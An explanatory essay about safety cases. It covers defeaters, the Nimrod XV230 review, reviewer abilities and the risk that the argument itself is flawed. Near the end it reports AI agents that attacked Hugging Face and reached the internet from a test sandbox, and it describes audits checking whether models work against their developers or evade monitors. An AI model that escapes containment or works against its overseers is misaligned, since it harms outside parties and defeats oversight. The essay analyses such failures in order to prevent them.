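By now a team has a coverage claim, an argument for it, test results and a list of changes that require new tests. Someone who didn't build the safeguard has to be able to judge whether the argument and results support the claim. Engineers in many industries collect this material in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines this as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular kind of deployment.

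Anthropic uses a longer definition from the UK AI Security Institute. Under this definition, people must also be able to understand the case, and the case applies to one use in one environment. A boiler moved from a laundry to a ship would therefore need a new case. Anthropic has published outlines of safety cases for AI systems and says a full one could run to hundreds of pages. A case for one safeguard can fit on a single page.

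### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A safety case consists of a claim, evidence for it, and an argument for why the evidence is enough. A defeater is a specific reason why the claim or the evidence might be wrong. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) writes defeaters as clauses that begin with "unless". For example, a small drone can fly safely in the current wind, unless there is turbulence higher up.

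A defeater is a weakness in the argument, such as "we tested only a new valve." An event such as "the valve rusts shut" belongs in a fault tree instead.

A safety case for the boiler's relief valve could look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | If the thermostat sticks and scale blocks the outlet, the relief valve keeps the pressure below 20 bar. |
| Argument | The valve opens at 12 bar and releases steam at least as fast as the boiler produces it, so the pressure stops rising in time. |
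| Evidence | In a test vessel with the burner locked on and the outlet closed, the pressure reached 35 bar with the valve blocked and 14 bar with it working. |
| Steam-space defeater | Unless the pressure rose more slowly in the test than it would in the boiler, because the test vessel has more room for steam. |
| Scale defeater | Unless hard water leaves scale in the valve, so that it opens late or only partway. |

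To answer the steam-space defeater, the engineers put steel blocks in the test vessel until it has as much room for steam as the boiler, then repeat the test. The pressure peaks at 15 bar. The doubt was reasonable, since the result changed, but the pressure is still well below 20 bar. The answer is convincing because the pressure could have exceeded 20 bar, and the engineers would then have had to withdraw the claim.

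The defeater about scale is unresolved because the engineers have tested only a new valve. A promise to inspect the valve every year wouldn't resolve it, because nobody knows how quickly scale builds up and the valve might be blocked after four months. The engineers could test valves that have spent three, six and twelve months in similar boilers. They could also narrow the claim to boilers with softened water, but they would then need evidence that softening the water keeps the valve clear.

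### Confidence from removing doubts

People usually support a claim by adding evidence in its favour. In eliminative argumentation, they list the reasons to doubt it, called defeaters, and become more confident as they remove them. This can change which tests they run. More tests of a clean valve wouldn't affect the scale defeater, but a few tests of old valves might settle it.

The engineers in the example have answered one of their two defeaters, but this doesn't make them 50 percent sure of the claim. Defeaters vary in importance, so a team could answer nine trivial ones and leave open the one that matters. Gohar and colleagues use the term "defeater hacking" for deliberately leaving out or misclassifying defeaters to make a case look stronger. They also found that many published defeaters are too vague to be useful and amount to "unless it doesn't work".

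Nobody can list every doubt, which is the main objection to eliminative argumentation. A team that has answered every doubt on its list may have left others out, and the experiments with shortened fault trees showed that people are poor at noticing what is missing. This problem applies just as much to a case with no list, and a list at least lets a critic see which doubts the team considered and add others.

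A team can also estimate roughly how many defeaters it has missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 defeaters and another, working separately, finds 10, with 6 on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 12, so she probably finds about half of all defeaters. If her 10 are half of the total, there are about 20. The two lists together contain 16, so about 4 are missing. This estimate is too low if some defeaters are hard for everyone to see. Reviewers with the same training may miss the same ones, much as programmers working separately made mistakes on the same inputs.

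Gohar and colleagues want teams to record each defeater, or doubt about the case, on a card so that someone else can check it later. They reviewed 46 papers, drew up 16 criteria for good records, and turned these into a form for recording what the doubt is, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it applies, and how the team is dealing with it.

One of their example cards concerns a drone that flies beyond its pilot's sight and combines several sensors, including radar and cameras, to avoid other aircraft. The designers assumed several sensors would be more reliable than one. But when the sensors are poorly calibrated, combining them can amplify errors they share, and the drone switches between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. According to the card, this happened in 15 of 100 test missions. The proposed remedy keeps the camera from pointing too close to the sun.

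The card lists this defeater as open, partly because some drones can't use the remedy. A reader can also see that the remedy deals with glare but not with the other causes on the card, cloud and radar clutter. A one-line defeater would have hidden that gap. Gohar and colleagues present only two worked examples in detail and haven't yet studied users, so nobody knows whether reviewers find more errors with the cards than without them.

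### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The British government asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to review the accident. According to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, he concluded that fuel had probably overflowed from a tank during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot pipe. Design flaws introduced in 1969, 1979 and 1989 contributed.

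The Nimrod already had a safety case, finished about 18 months before XV230 was lost. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) says that the defence company BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew it up, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost over £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

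The review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, criticises BAE Systems for leaving 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified". Some hazards were in both groups, including H73, a catastrophic fire around the hot pipe. The analysis also contained errors of fact and put risks in the wrong categories. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems nevertheless gave the Ministry's team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the job properly and that they could sign it off.

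Haddon-Cave thought the main problem was a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. In a passage quoted by Bruxelles2 (2009), he writes that the safety case essentially became a paperwork exercise. People who already believed the aircraft was safe had little reason to worry about an unfinished hazard log, and their work was "probatively blind", meaning that it gave assurance without showing whether the aircraft was safe.

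The flying record was also weaker evidence than it seemed. The last of the three design flaws dated from 1989, so when work on the safety case began in 2001, the aircraft had flown in that form for only about 12 years. Even if there had been no serious fires in that time, counting each year as one test gives a 95 percent upper limit of 22 percent a year on the chance of such a fire across the whole fleet. In fact, Risktec reports earlier incidents that should have served as a warning.

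Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes Haddon-Cave's conclusion that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. This is better supported than most such claims made after an accident, because BAE Systems' analysts had identified the fire hazard and given it a number but had not properly assessed it.

### What an independent reviewer must be able to do

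The Ministry of Defence accepted the case with little challenge, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, which quotes Haddon-Cave's complaint that the Ministry and QinetiQ "did not ask some intelligent questions". QinetiQ was independent of BAE Systems, but this didn't help, because independence only removes one reason to overlook a problem. A reviewer also has to be able to do the following:

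1. **Read the full hazard log and the evidence behind it.** Anyone who had counted the open hazards would have known that the Nimrod case wasn't finished.
2. **Examine the system itself.** A reviewer could have looked at where overflowing fuel would run and what it could touch.
3. **Understand the system well enough to see what is missing.** Someone who can check only whether every box contains an entry won't notice a hazard in the wrong category.
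4. **Refuse to approve the case.** The refusal has to stop or limit the use of the system, and the reviewer shouldn't lose work because of it.
5. **Follow open items until someone resolves them with evidence.** Otherwise an item can stay open while the system goes into service.

A customer can check some of these abilities by planting faults in a copy of the case and giving it to the reviewer. For example, the customer could delete one assumption, put two hazards in the wrong category and replace a test report with one for an older model. If the reviewer finds only one of the four faults, their approval of the real case is weak evidence that the case is sound.

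### When the argument itself is wrong

Even a good reviewer can miss a mistake. In *Probing the improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) point out that a calculated probability applies only if the argument behind it is sound. The underlying theory may be flawed, the model may represent the problem poorly, or the arithmetic may contain an error.

Suppose that an argument puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and if it is, the risk is 1 in 100. The total risk is then

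0.999 × 0.000000001 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00001,

or about 1 in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the calculated figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the analysts refine their calculation and get one in a trillion, the total hardly changes. If they halve the chance of a flaw, the total falls by half.

It is hard to say what the risk would be if the argument were flawed. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* suggests going back to what one would have believed without the argument. If an election model gives a candidate a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning and the model turns out to be broken, a reasonable estimate is closer to 50 percent. For a safeguard, the natural starting point is the risk without it, and without a working valve the boiler would burst. If a flaw in the argument would mean that the valve never works, a 1 percent chance of a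 flaw adds about one percentage point to the valve's probability of failure on demand, which is ten times the chance that the valve in the first example sticks.

Some small probabilities don't need this correction. In the essay's example, Bob is one of a billion players in a lottery, so his chance of winning is one in a billion. Someone who may have misunderstood how the lottery works has no particular reason to raise that figure, because Bob is still one player among a billion. A safeguard's low estimated chance of failure depends on the argument that it works, so doubt about that argument should raise the estimate.

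The 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is an assumption, and people seldom have the records to estimate it well. The calculation still helps show which number matters. A team that has calculated a risk of one in a billion should ask whether it can be 99.9 percent sure of its own reasoning. If it can't, its time is better spent on a second argument that doesn't share the first one's assumptions than on refining its risk estimate.

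### Safety cases at AI companies

In September 2026, two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because models develop new behaviour as they become more capable.

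The guidelines cover how developers train a model to behave well, how they contain it, and how they monitor it. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they apply only to this kind of training, not to the use of a model inside or outside the company.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the review process in more detail. After the safety case is finished, another member of the team looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent report with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the training run. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security weakness, OpenAI has to begin pausing every training run it affects.

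The dissent report is a good way to find defeaters, because someone has the job of looking for them. The rule about new problems would also have helped in May 2026, when staff saw agents reaching the internet and the tests continued. But the person writing the dissent belongs to the team, and the people with a veto work for a company that wants to release its models. A developer should write the first version of the case because it knows its system best, but it is much less suited to deciding whether the case is good enough.

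By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage of development, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A committee of its foundation's board may oversee these decisions.

The blogger Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries that OpenAI relies on listing risks one by one, an objection people also make to eliminative argumentation. He would also count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident, even if a safeguard stopped it. This would give reviewers more evidence, since an attempt can reveal a false assumption about the model before anyone is harmed.

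David Robinson, who oversaw OpenAI's safety reports for 12 model launches, resigned and criticised the company's culture, according to CNA's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. He argued that OpenAI was moving too fast to take enough care, and that advanced AI needs safeguards more like those in nuclear power and aviation. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Both statements can be true, because a company can stop when it finds a serious problem and still write its safety reports too quickly to find others.

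OpenAI has also brought in outsiders. On 16 November it signed agreements with four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, as described by Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and examine four claims:

- Training did not encourage models to work against their developers.
- Models don't do this in demanding tests.
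- Models haven't tried to do it while in use inside the company.
- If a model reasoned about doing it, OpenAI could detect that reasoning.

These claims are specific enough for Apollo to find one of them false. Apollo can see training data, unreleased models and the behaviour that monitors have flagged, so it meets the first requirement for a reviewer much better than someone who receives only a finished report. The publication terms are more restrictive. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Zvi approves of the four organisations but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam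 Altman, promised in September.

### Whether the decision maker understands the case

A reviewer may approve a good safety case that the person in charge doesn't understand. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) think this is becoming more likely. A good case used to be evidence that its authors understood the system. Now people have less time to examine a case, and an AI model can produce a coherent one that nobody has thought through.

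They propose adding a document that explains why the understanding behind the case is good enough. The people who write it check whether the argument is consistent, rests on facts, agrees with outside sources, and uses simplifications that are close enough to the truth. In the boiler example, the engineers assume that the pressure rises at a steady 0.1 bar a second. That isn't exactly right, but it does no harm as long as the valve opens with time to spare.

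The decision maker also writes a personal statement and supports it by showing that she can explain the case, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. She lists what she doesn't understand and says whether it matters. A feeling of understanding is not enough, as the experiments with zippers showed. Predictions are especially useful because they can be wrong. For example, someone who claims to understand the relief valve should be able to say what happens if a mechanic fits a burner twice as large.

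Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an imaginary company that makes robots to work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write their code. The analysis led them to change the system and the safety case as well as the documents. They devised tests for the decision maker, but nobody has taken them yet, so we don't know whether people who pass make better decisions. They note that AI developers don't currently give customers safety cases for the models they sell. A company like the one in the example would have to make its own case while knowing little about the model, which is the most important part.

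### Four verdicts

A review should end with a verdict that someone can act on. "Safe" and "unsafe" are too coarse, because they don't distinguish a safeguard that failed a good test from one that nobody has tested properly. Four verdicts are enough for most purposes:

| Verdict | When to give it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | The evidence applies wherever the failure could occur, and no serious defeater is open. | A plant stores no toxic gas, so no tank of it can leak. |
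| Covered under stated conditions | The safeguard works as long as someone keeps certain conditions true. | The relief valve works if it is free of scale and the boiler has its original burner. |
| Not shown | The evidence would look much the same if the safeguard didn't work. | An AI model behaves well in tests that it recognises. |
| Not covered | A test, a calculation or an incident shows that the failure gets through. | The relief valve takes two seconds to open, and a surge bursts the boiler in less than one. |

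Each verdict applies to one failure, so the relief valve appears twice. If a verdict has conditions, the reviewer should name who must maintain them and say what happens if they no longer hold. For the boiler, that could mean shutting it down whenever the water softener stops working.

How much evidence a team needs depends on how bad the failure would be. Suppose that a safeguard has to work ten times a year. The table shows how the number of tests grows with the harm, using the 3/n rule for tests without a failure:

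| Harm if the safeguard fails | Failures the owner accepts | Highest acceptable probability of failure on demand | Passes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An hour of lost work | One a year | 1 in 10 | 30 |
| Loss of a customer's records | One in 100 years | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Several deaths | One in 100,000 years | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |

A team could do 30 tests in an afternoon, but few teams could do 3 million realistic ones. In the last row, the chance of a flaw in the argument is also probably far greater than one in a million. Better test results can't make up for that, so the team has to remove the hazard, add protection that doesn't depend on the same argument, or not use the system. Barrett and colleagues likewise find that the most critical decisions need far more rigour and evidence than everyday reliability.

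The possible harm also determines what a team should do when the verdict is "not shown". If the worst outcome is an hour of lost work, the team can reasonably start using the safeguard and watch how it performs. If people could die or outsiders could be harmed, the team should treat "not shown" as "not covered". When OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests in July 2026, the right verdict on the repaired sandbox was "not shown". An escape could harm other companies, so OpenAI should have waited to restart the tests.
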